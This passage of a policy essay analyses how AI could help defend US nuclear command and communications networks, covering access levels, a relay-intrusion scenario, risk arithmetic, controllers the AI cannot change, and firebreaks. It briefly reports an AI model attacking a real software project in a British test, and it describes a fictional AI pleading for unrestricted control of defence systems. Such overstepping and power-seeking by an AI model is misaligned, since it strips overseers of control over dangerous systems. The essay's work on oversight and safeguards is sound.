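Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) reports that testers used fairly simple tools to take control of American weapon systems in development, mostly undetected. Poor password management and unencrypted communications made this easier. The officials in charge had believed their systems were secure. The audit's findings are eight years old and cover weapons in general, so they are weak evidence about any particular part of NC3 now.

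In 2022 GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American warheads, had little assurance that its subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. According to ASIS International, NNSA also had no overall plan for securing operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. These computers often lack encryption, error logs and password protection, and the engineers who run them may not be security specialists.

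The warheads themselves have been safer because they are old. According to HSToday, NNSA officials told GAO that current weapons generally contain little at-risk information technology, but that those entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more.

Congress has ordered several programmes to deal with these problems. The Pentagon must assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year. A 2023 law created a team to defend the system against specific threats, according to GovWin IQ's *Key Defense Cybersecurity Provisions in the FY 2024 NDAA*. Another law, reprinted by Counsel Stack, lists nuclear deterrence first among the missions that a Strategic Cybersecurity Program must protect. The programme also covers components still in development. According to PolicyRisk, its office is inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive communications.

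It is unclear how well these programmes work. In January 2026 the Department of War's Office of Inspector General opened an audit of whether the Pentagon has reduced the cyber risks to its high-risk NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). The results may stay secret.

### The tasks compared

The table gives the access each task needs on the six-level scale. The last two columns give examples of how a failure could break each half of the always/never rule.

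| Task | Access level | Status in late 2026 | Failure on the "always" side | Failure on the "never" side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in code | 1 | In use on civilian software, proposed for the military | A bad repair blocks a genuine order | A bad repair weakens a check on codes |
| Check supplied parts | 1 | Conventional checks in use, AI mostly proposed | A part that fails on command gets through | A part that leaks codes gets through |
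| Watch networks | 2 | Work under way in American NC3 | An unnoticed intruder blocks orders | An unnoticed intruder plants a false warning |
| Isolate intruders | 4 | In use on commercial networks, no known use in NC3 | The program cuts a link that crews need | The program cuts the link that would show a warning is false |
| Reroute communications | 4, or 5 for launch orders | An Air Force aim | An order goes down a dead route | A practice order reaches live crews |
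| Check sensor data | 2 or 3 | In development | The program rejects a real attack | The program accepts a false one |
| Guard sites and materials | 2, or 4 if it controls doors | Conventional alarms in use, AI proposed | Crews cannot get to their posts | A thief gets in |
| Intercept missiles | Closest to 4 | Automatic modes in use | Interceptors miss the missiles aimed at command posts | A false track enters nuclear warning |

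### Finding flaws in code

To find flaws in a program, an AI reads the code, guesses where an unusual input might cause an error, writes that input and tries it on an offline copy. If the copy crashes or reveals something secret, the flaw is real. An engineer can confirm this by repeating the test, without having to trust the AI's reasoning. The AI can then draft a repair, which engineers test and install.

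An AI's report that it found no flaws is worth much less than a report of a flaw, because engineers can confirm a flaw by repeating the test but can't confirm that there are none. To check how thorough the AI is, they can plant flaws and count how many it finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, it is probably thorough, though real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones. A second model from another company might also find flaws that the first missed or hid.

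AI is already good at finding security flaws in civilian software. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in the Firefox browser, since repaired. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits to a project in which companies such as Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon use its models for defence. BISI expects AI to make finding and exploiting flaws cheaper, faster and less dependent on scarce experts, which would also help attackers.

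A military has an advantage in finding flaws in its own systems because it has the source code, which an attacker usually has to steal or reconstruct. But it has to repair every flaw, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, and a nuclear system may need to be certified again after it is changed.

The best time to look for flaws is therefore before a system enters service. Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman III, is a good candidate. GAO reports that the Air Force and its contractor have still not settled the design of Sentinel's software, and they have rescheduled the missile's first flight for March 2028. The delay is expensive, but engineers can fix a flaw found now by changing the design instead of visiting hundreds of silos.

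### Checking supplied parts

Inspectors can compare X-ray images of a circuit board with its design, measure how much power it draws, and check its built-in software against an approved copy. Image-recognition software could do much of the comparing.

To use invented figures, suppose a military buys 1,000 boards and a spy has tampered with five of them. If inspectors only have time to examine 100 boards closely, they have about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one bad board. If AI lets them scan all 1,000, and each scan catches 90 per cent of bad boards, they are almost certain to find at least one and learn that the supplier has a problem. But there is still about a 41 per cent chance that the scan misses at least one bad board, so they would have to reject or re-examine the whole batch.

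A digital signature proves who released a software update, but not that the update is harmless. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian spies put malicious code into updates that the company then signed and sent to thousands of customers. These included the US Energy Department, of which NNSA is part, though the department said the code had reached only its business networks. A program that ran each update on an isolated copy of the system might have detected the code contacting an unfamiliar server, but the code waited up to two weeks before doing anything, so a short test would have missed it.

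### Watching networks

A monitoring program learns which machines normally communicate, when, and how much, and it alerts an analyst to anything unusual. It needs live data but no power to change anything. This method should work better on nuclear networks than on office networks, because traffic on nuclear networks is probably more regular.

A crisis would make intrusions harder to detect. Commanders would send more messages, crews would switch to back-up equipment, and people would log in at unusual hours. A program trained on routine activity might flag much of this as suspicious just when a real intrusion was most likely. Exercises would provide some better training data, but there is none from an actual nuclear war.

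The same monitoring can find faults that no enemy caused. In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour, and the Air Force blamed a faulty piece of hardware. If small errors had been building up beforehand, a monitoring program could have detected them and prompted a repair.

In American nuclear command, control and communications, AI seems to have gone furthest in monitoring. In War on the Rocks in June 2026, Scharre and Depp gave cybersecurity as their example of continuing work but named no systems. A House Armed Services Committee proposal for weapons generally would test near-real-time cyber monitoring on at least three more weapon platforms and try it in command-and-control systems, according to a committee document on the 2027 defence bill.

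Strategic Command has spoken mostly in broad terms about using AI to defend nuclear systems. At its March 2026 summit on NC3 cybersecurity, specialists discussed machine learning and quantum communications (U.S. Strategic Command, 2026). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Correll has said the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions. Colonel Rose of the Space Force was slightly more specific in 2025, when she said that trends in cybersecurity data could be useful to decision-makers. These accounts don't establish that an AI can disconnect anything on a nuclear network.

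### One intrusion under three arrangements

Suppose a network of six relays carries messages between a command post and missile crews. An intruder logs in to the first relay with a stolen password and reaches another relay every five minutes. A monitoring program detects the intrusion after two minutes. The times in this example are invented.

| Minute | Alert only | Action after approval | Automatic isolation that a person can reverse |
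|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intruder enters relay 1 | Intruder enters relay 1 | Intruder enters relay 1 |
| 2 | Program alerts an analyst | Program alerts an analyst and proposes cutting off relay 1 | Program cuts off relay 1 and alerts an analyst |
| 5 | Intruder reaches relay 2 | Intruder reaches relay 2, and the program adds it to the proposal | Intruder is stuck on relay 1 |
| 6 | Analyst opens the alert | Analyst opens the alert | Analyst opens the alert |
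| 8 | Analyst is still checking | Analyst approves, and the program cuts off both relays | Analyst is still checking |
| 10 | Intruder reaches relay 3 | | |
| 12 | Analyst confirms the intrusion and calls an engineer | | Analyst confirms the intrusion and leaves relay 1 off |
| 15 | Intruder reaches relay 4 | | |
| 18 | Engineer cuts off four relays | | |
| Relays lost | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

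Letting the program do the disconnecting once an analyst approves stops the intruder ten minutes sooner than an alert alone. The program's disconnecting saves six of those minutes. The other four come from a shorter check by the analyst, who may simply be accepting what the program proposes. If the analyst took the full six minutes to check, the intruder would reach a third relay.

Now suppose the alarm is false, and the unusual traffic comes from a technician installing an approved update. With alerts only, the analyst works this out by minute 12 and the network loses nothing. With automatic isolation, relay 1 goes offline at minute 2 and comes back at about minute 15, after the analyst finds the mistake and an engineer reconnects it.

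Those 13 minutes would usually be harmless. Even 50 such mistakes a year would take the relay offline for only about 11 hours, or 0.12 per cent of the time. But if relay 1 were the only working route to a group of silos, an order sent at minute 5 would arrive ten minutes late. In Blair's schedule, the last silo missile leaves about seven minutes after crews begin checking the order, so with that delay the missiles could be in their silos when the warheads landed, although a submarine could still fire later.

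An enemy who imitated an intrusion on one relay after another might also get the program to shut down the whole network.

Engineers could limit this danger with a simple controller that the AI cannot change. It would never disconnect more than one relay at a time, or the last working route to any force, and it would reconnect a relay after 15 minutes unless a person confirmed the isolation. Inspectors could check these rules much as they check a coded lock. The rules would sometimes stop the AI from cutting off an intruder, for example one who had reached the last working route, but a military that puts the "always" requirement first might accept that.

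Isolation can also weaken the "never" half. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command ruled out an attack partly by phoning NORAD and checking sensor data. If a program had detected corrupted data and cut those links, the officers would have seen missiles on their screens and had fewer ways to check whether they were real.

### Rerouting communications

A routing program measures the delay, errors and signs of interference on each path, then moves traffic to a better one. If an enemy is jamming a radio link, the program might change frequency or switch to a land line. Managing the network this way requires level 4 access, while sending the launch order requires level 5.

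General Neuman wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a president's order, but AI may be more useful for keeping several paths working so that the order can be sent by all of them. If each of three independent paths has a 90 per cent chance of delivering a message, sending it by all three succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. An AI that picked one path and succeeded 98 per cent of the time would do worse.

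The calculation holds only if the paths are independent. In 1961 Strategic Air Command lost several supposedly separate lines at once because they all ran through the same relay station. An AI with level 1 access could search for hidden connections like this on an offline map of the network. That might do more for the "always" half than clever routing, and it carries much less risk.

### Checking sensor data

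A program can detect false data by checking whether an object's movement is physically possible, whether a recording has repeated, and whether other sensors agree. If it alerts engineers that a satellite's clock has drifted, it has level 2 access. Advising a warning team to ignore that satellite requires level 3 access, even if the software is the same, because the program is then advising on a possible attack.

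This work may matter more as other defences improve, because an attacker who cannot break into a warning centre might try to deceive the people inside it. Shaw and colleagues worry that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough when AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less reliable. But the checking software becomes another target, and using the same software for satellites and radars would make them less independent of each other.

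### Guarding sites, materials and people

In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the outside of a building that held highly enriched uranium. Alarms went off, but false alarms were so common that guards were slow to respond, and some of the cameras were broken. Software that checked each alarm against video to rule out animals and wind might have led the guards to take the alarms seriously, but it would have needed working cameras.

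Software could also help detect theft by insiders. It might check the measured weight of uranium against the site's records, door logs and radiation readings to find small losses that no single check would show. Some serious mistakes could be caught without AI. In August 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because nobody had noticed that the warheads were real, and the error went undiscovered for about a day and a half. An ordinary inventory system that blocked the release of any warhead without a valid order could have prevented the flight.

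A program that only alerts guards has level 2 access, while one that locks doors has level 4. Locking doors might trap a thief, but it might also keep a launch crew out of its control centre. Monitoring staff for signs of blackmail or distress needs no control over equipment, but a false accusation could take a reliable officer off duty. Staff who feared this might hide problems they would otherwise report.

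### Intercepting missiles

Missile defence gives machines more freedom to act than any other task here. The Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot both have automatic modes in which the system selects targets and fires unless the crew stops it. Directive 3000.09 exempts some human-supervised systems of this kind from senior-level review, because an attack may come too fast for a crew to approve each shot. Firing an interceptor does not affect the control of nuclear weapons, so the task fits the access scale only loosely, with Level 4 the closest match.

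AI could help most in telling real warheads from decoys. Suppose a defender has 40 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of a hit, and fires four at each warhead. Each warhead then has about a 94 per cent chance of being hit, and the defender has enough interceptors for ten warheads. If the software classifies five decoys as warheads, the defender wastes 20 interceptors and has enough left for only five real warheads.

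The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, reports two missile-defence results from the 2025 fiscal year, which began in October 2024. A system on Guam showed an initial ability to intercept a medium-range ballistic missile, and Aegis tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic missile in a simulated engagement. These results concern sensors and interceptors, and do not show that more autonomy would improve the systems or that the systems could stop a large Russian attack.

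Mistakes in missile defence can also affect nuclear command because, according to the Congressional Research Service, some radars serve both. If new software on a shared radar misclassified an object, the error could waste an interceptor and make a nuclear attack look more likely. Keeping a separate copy of the raw radar data for the warning teams would reduce this risk.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

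Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages, and digital signatures keep them from forging messages or software updates. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that a team of AI agents developed and checked the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. For a larger version, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which is still far too much work for any attacker.

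On 30 November Anthropic published a more important finding about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the two main American standards for resisting quantum computers. The attack it describes needs a quantum computer, and the cryptographer Noah Stephens-Davidowitz said that running it would take unrealistic resources, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Christopher Peikert, another cryptographer who assessed the work, said it made a different family of lattice designs look more secure. Defenders can therefore use the finding to decide what to buy as well as to identify risks.

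Two days later the American government revealed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in encryption already in use. Three agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times) reports that an official declined to name the companies and said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published work.

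The NSA, one of the three agencies, used stronger language in its own announcement, calling the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat". The two statements are compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit yet could still expose today's secrets later. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them in the future, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

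The NSA's warning applies to national security systems, which include military command and control, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. No agency has said that anyone can read or forge nuclear orders. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption would not by itself reveal the codes printed on cards in launch crews' safes.

The agencies mostly want operators to replace old encryption faster, starting with a list of where they use it. The Pentagon had already ordered such a list for all its systems, including weapons (Collins, 2025, *Pentagon Orders Components to Maintain Cryptography Inventory, Designate PQC Migration Leads*). An AI could compile much of the list by reading offline copies of code, which is level 1 work.

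Replacing weak encryption will take far longer than finding it. New national security equipment must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and federal agencies must finish switching by 2030, five years earlier than previously required. Some hardware cannot accept new signature checks after purchase, so the military would have to replace it. The Navy plans to fly its E-6B aircraft, which relay orders to submarines, until 2038. The NSA advises operators to isolate systems they cannot upgrade and watch those systems' live traffic for weak encryption, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

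## Whether military reluctance keeps an aligned AI from defending nuclear systems

Defenders could start on several of these tasks now, using offline copies. A pessimist might still argue that AI will never get close enough to nuclear systems to protect them:

1. Militaries will not give AI access to nuclear command.
2. Defending nuclear systems requires that access.
3. Attackers who use AI face no such limit.
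4. So even an aligned AI could not defend nuclear systems in time.

If this is right, making AI trustworthy would do little to protect nuclear systems, because militaries would deny it access while attackers used whatever AI they had.

The argument works only if "access" means the same thing in the first two premises. Militaries refuse to let AI decide on a launch (level 6), but a defender does not need that power to remove an intruder from a network. Defenders do need to find flaws in software, but militaries do not refuse to let an AI do that on an offline copy (level 1). The two premises are most likely to be true together at level 4, where an AI changes live supporting systems.

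### What militaries refuse

The Pentagon's conduct in 2026 suggests that it did not refuse AI access in general. In May its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find and repair software flaws across the government, according to CNA's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos to patch cyber gaps*. At the time, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk and was preparing to remove the company's products from its work.

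A month later, an American official said that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computers within hours during a test (WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). It was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*). US Cyber Command and the NSA have set up a task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks (The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*).

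Militaries already use AI inside NC3 too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) say that narrow AI, built for one kind of task, is used to monitor equipment, detect anomalies and predict failures. Their most specific example is Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data was previously kept in separate systems, so NORAD could not see it all together.

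A defender of the first premise could reply that no AI in these examples controls anything on a nuclear network. A classified network may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner also say that nuclear planners have preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and a large language model's reasoning is none of these. AI Frontiers quotes a study that found nuclear command has used "automation but not autonomy" for decades.

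No single decision could open all of American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the system's roughly 250 parts belong to different services, commands and Pentagon offices. Each owner could refuse access, so military reluctance would more plausibly make access slow and uneven than prevent it altogether. Slow access could still be a serious problem if attackers move faster.

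People who firmly oppose giving AI the launch decision may still want it to inform that decision, as Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, does. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he wants AI to forecast how an enemy would react to American strikes. In his hypothetical example, a model predicts that if the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, there would be a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. He also wants a model to rank nuclear strike options for commanders by how likely each is to end the war.

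Peters's limit on AI depends on who makes the decision, so a military that followed it might let AI advise on nuclear strikes (level 3) but not let it disconnect an infected server (level 4).

### Which defences need fast action on live systems

Software flaws usually exist for years before anyone exploits them, so defenders have time to find and remove them offline. Monitoring needs only read access. Only a few threats develop so quickly that an AI might have to act on a live system, and each can be met with a defense that does not involve AI.

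| Threat | Possible substitute | What the substitute could miss |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder spreading between relays | Fixed limits on which machines can communicate | An attack that uses permitted connections |
| Jamming of a radio link | Radios that switch frequency on a set pattern, and several separate paths | A jammer that covers all the frequencies |
| False sensor data | A simple program that compares raw satellite and radar data | A deception that fools both |
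| Missiles aimed at a command post | Mobile command posts and existing automatic interceptors | Convincing decoys |

Isolation, the oldest of these defences, prevents an intruder on the internet from logging in to a computer. But someone still has to bring in updates and spare parts. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was cut off from the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. An expert told Shaw and colleagues, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." False radar signals and threats to staff would work even against an isolated network.

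Old hardware offers some protection for similar reasons. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carries nuclear orders. Few attackers know such equipment well, and its programs are small enough for a person to read in full. But spare parts run out, the engineers retire, and the machines may not be able to run new encryption. The United States is replacing much of this equipment, so its protection is temporary.

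Simple software may be the best substitute for AI. In the earlier example of six relays, a rule that accepted logins only from two maintenance terminals would probably have stopped the intruder with the stolen password at the first relay, and an inspector could check the rule in an afternoon. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators of power plants, waterworks and similar facilities to ask whether an established tool already meets their needs before they try AI. CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries.

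An AI that acts by itself is most useful when an intrusion is new, spreads within minutes and comes when analysts are too busy to respond. Such cases are a real but narrow gap in the defence, and they are also where a mistaken disconnection could do the most harm. Even a crisis does not always require such speed. Shanahan notes that leaders may have only minutes in a launch-on-warning scenario but days or weeks in others.

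### Limits on attackers

Attackers do have some advantages. They don't have to certify their software, keep a network running or worry about delaying a genuine order. In a scenario from a Lawfare article, a country with AI as capable as people could use "100 million Alan Turings" to attack its enemies' cyber defences.

Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. They estimate that six experts working for a year might produce one promising idea for breaking a code, at a cost of about a million dollars, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each idea costs 30 cents, so the agents would be better value even if each of their ideas had only about one three-millionth of the experts' chance of success.

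This depends on being able to check easily whether an idea works. Someone planning to disable a nuclear command system can't check each attempt on a computer, as a codebreaker can. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts point out that an attacker can't test malware against the real target. Defenders have the advantage here because they own the equipment and can repeat an attack on a copy as often as they like.

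A state trying to disarm its rival would need nearly everything to work, since a single surviving submarine could retaliate. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that disabling a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed would be very difficult even for an early superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that near-certainty of success would be very hard to reach, although they consider a cyberattack perhaps the most plausible way to stop a country from retaliating.

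But an intruder who only wants to spy or cause confusion can tolerate frequent failure. They might start a crisis by accident, for example by disturbing a warning network while copying files from it. The difficulty of disarming a nuclear state is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make a first strike attractive, but it protects much less against a smaller intrusion that goes wrong.

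A government that sent an autonomous agent into a rival's nuclear network would also be relying on it to do only what it was told. A careful government would hesitate to do this after Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test. A reckless government or a criminal group might not, so the third premise is true of only some attackers.

### Whether the defence would come too late

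AI speeds up attackers as well as defenders, and Michael expected Anthropic's rivals to have similar models soon. According to The Decoder, Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that comparable hacking tools could be widely available within 6 to 24 months.

Nuclear forces change much more slowly. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Software repairs should be faster, but engineers must still test and certify them.

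Suppose an AI finds 100 flaws in a nuclear communications system, and engineers can repair and certify 20 a year. If attackers get an equally good AI after two years, 60 flaws will remain. Giving the defensive AI more access to the live network would not speed up repairs, because the delay comes from testing and certification. More test equipment and more inspectors would help, and so would repairing the most dangerous flaws first. An AI could also draft repairs and run tests offline.

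The pessimist is therefore right that the defence could come too late, but military reluctance to use AI may not be the main reason. A military that welcomed AI but kept the same certification process would still have the 60 flaws.

Generous and colleagues doubt that repairs would be enough even if they came quickly, because it is unclear whether any credible change to existing systems would protect them from weaknesses that AI finds. They think it would be safer to prepare a wider variety of weapons that do not share weaknesses, so that the United States could always retaliate. This would not require giving AI any access to nuclear command, but they admit it could provoke an arms race. It would also do little to prevent a false warning.

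### A barrier against faulty and hijacked defenders

The pessimist's argument depends on the excluded AI being aligned, and a military can't be sure that it is. The rule that keeps out a good defender also keeps out an AI that is faulty, reckless or under an enemy's control, and the tests available in 2026 cannot reliably tell them apart.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* describes a fictional scenario in which an AI that has already produced cancer treatments and new defences begs American leaders for unrestricted access to all defence systems, insisting that nothing less than AI control will be enough. An aligned AI that believed this might make the same request as a hostile one that wanted power. The leaders could therefore learn little about whether the AI was aligned from the request or from how well the AI argued for it.

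An aligned AI with live access would also give attackers a new target. CISA warns that an AI's permanent connection can give attackers a way into the equipment it monitors. If one model guarded many parts of NC3, an attacker who learned to deceive it might get into all of them at once. Using different models would reduce this danger, but the military would have to test and protect each one.

Keeping AI out would also let some attacks succeed that an AI could have stopped. Whether the barrier is still worthwhile depends on how likely such attacks are and how often the AI would itself cause a disaster.

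### A test of benefit and risk

Let *a* be the yearly chance that an attack on nuclear systems causes a catastrophe, *s* the share of those catastrophes that the AI would prevent, and *r* the yearly chance that the AI causes one. Without the AI, the yearly risk is *a*. With it, the risk is about (1 − *s*)*a* + *r*. Deploying the AI reduces the total risk only if

*r* < *s* × *a*

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe from an attack is 1 in 10,000 and the AI would prevent half of them. To reduce the overall risk, the AI must itself have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 60,000 system-years without a failure, equivalent to 1,000 copies running for 60 years.

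These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real chance of such an attack. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe from attack | Share the AI prevents | AI's own yearly risk must be below | Failure-free system-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/2 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/2 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
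| 1 in 100,000 | 1/2 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

The safer the nuclear system already is, the safer the AI has to be, so officials who overestimated the threat tenfold would accept an AI ten times too dangerous.

The AI also has to do better than the best alternative, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose offline repairs and simple software would prevent 40 per cent of the catastrophes at almost no risk, and adding an AI with live access would raise this to 50 per cent. Live access then prevents only a further 10 per cent of the catastrophes, so its risk has to stay below 1 in 100,000, as in the third row. This is a strong reason to try the low-access measures first, because live access adds less if they already prevent many of the catastrophes.

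A government might reasonably set an even stricter limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) says that AI could improve nuclear surety, planning and maintenance, but that its use must prioritise minimising catastrophic risks. If a government wanted the AI to prevent at least ten times as much risk as it added, the limit in the main example would fall from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000. One argument for this margin is that the added and prevented risks are both guesses, and the people who want to deploy the AI may guess too favourably.

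No military could collect 60,000 system-years of experience with a new AI. Even if one could, most of those years would be peaceful, so they would provide little evidence about how the AI behaves in a nuclear crisis. The case for deployment therefore has to rest mostly on limits built into the design.

Suppose the AI tries to make a dangerous disconnection once every ten years. A controller like the one in the relay example fails to block one such attempt in 1,000. When it fails, crews and back-up links fail to recover in time once in 100 cases. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is

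0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

This is 1 in a million, well below the limit of 1 in 20,000. The evidence is also much easier to collect, because the rule of three requires about 30 clean system-years for the AI, 3,000 clean trials of the controller and 300 successful recovery exercises.

This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and they may not be. An enemy who hijacked the AI could search for a gap in the controller and use it at the worst moment. If this raised the controller's failure rate to 1 in 10, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000, twice the limit. The controller therefore has to be simple enough for inspectors to check completely.

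### Making access gradual

Most proposals for safer use give AI a little access at a time or put a barrier between it and the most dangerous equipment. Each measure protects against only some failures.

| Measure | What it protects against | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Offline work first | Direct damage to live systems | Theft of the AI's list of flaws, or a bad repair that engineers install |
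| Data that flows only outwards | An attacker entering the network through the AI | Bad advice to analysts |
| Reversible actions only | Lasting damage from a mistake | Harm before anyone reverses it |
| Independent fallback | Loss of service when the AI fails | Mistakes by staff who are out of practice |
| Separation from launch functions | An AI error reaching launch equipment | People acting on a false warning |
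| Agreements between rivals | Some attacks and misunderstandings | Secret violations |

CISA's guidance is the most detailed official model for the first four. Operators first try the AI on test equipment, then on more realistic hardware that is not in service, and only then on the live system. The live system sends data out to the AI, so the AI needs no permanent connection into it. CISA advises operators to limit how far an AI can control equipment without a person in the loop, and warns that problems can grow before anyone notices. Operators should also set performance thresholds below which the system returns to running without AI.

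The guidance is voluntary and CISA wrote it for civilian infrastructure, but much of it would suit nuclear communications. The main difficulty is human approval, because a missile crew waiting for an order may not be able to wait ten minutes for an engineer, as the operator of a waterworks often can.

A military could use each stage to collect evidence on whether to move to the next. For example, an AI could spend a year proposing disconnections while analysts decided whether to carry them out. Engineers could then count how many proposals would have cut a link that crews needed. If several would have, the AI should not get permission to act alone, however many intruders it had caught.

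Crews also need to practice working without the AI. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. A command post could switch the AI off for one day a month and have crews handle messages and alarms themselves. If they struggled, the military would know that the AI had become harder to remove than its designers intended.

### Firebreaks and agreements between rivals

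Firebreaks are automatic barriers that block any step towards nuclear use unless a person approves it, and the main idea behind them is separation from launch functions. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposed them at a conference of Nobel laureates in July. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) wants any AI that assists early warning to remain physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, including during a war, which conflicts with Peters' idea of having a model rank strike options.

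Firebreaks would still let AI defend nuclear systems. An AI with no physical route to the launch equipment could search an offline copy of the launch software for flaws, or watch a warning network for intruders. Firebreaks are therefore a better rule than a general ban on AI in NC3, which would also prohibit the safest defensive work.

People can still carry information across a firebreak, though. A warning officer who believes a false alert can pass it to the president by telephone, even if no cable connects the warning system to the command system. Firebreaks therefore have to be combined with independent sensors and enough time to check an alert.

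The Pentagon's plans could also make separation harder, because the more systems share data, the harder it is to show that no path leads from an AI to launch equipment. Its strategy for connecting the sensors and commanders of all the services includes linking NC3 and relies on AI to organise the incoming data, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

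Rivals could agree on some of these limits. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls for technical talks on firebreaks, regular reports on how each military uses AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

Verification is the hardest part. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI is safe, and Fujimoto and Benz doubt the time is right for formal arms control on AI. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without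 binding limits.

A firebreak might be easier to verify than an AI's behaviour, because inspectors can look for a physical connection without examining the model. Secrecy would still hinder inspections. Reports could be less intrusive, because a state could declare that it uses AI to monitor nuclear networks but not to change them, without naming the software or the networks.

Rivals could also promise to stay out of one another's nuclear command networks. If they kept the promise, attacks would become less likely and they would have less need to give a defensive AI live access. But they would be tempted to break it, because intelligence agencies want to know what a rival's nuclear forces are doing.

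A military can separate its own AI from its launch equipment without waiting for any of these agreements. Doing so reduces the risk of an accidental launch even if no rival does the same, and it gives up little useful defence, because a program that looks for intruders does not need the ability to launch missiles.
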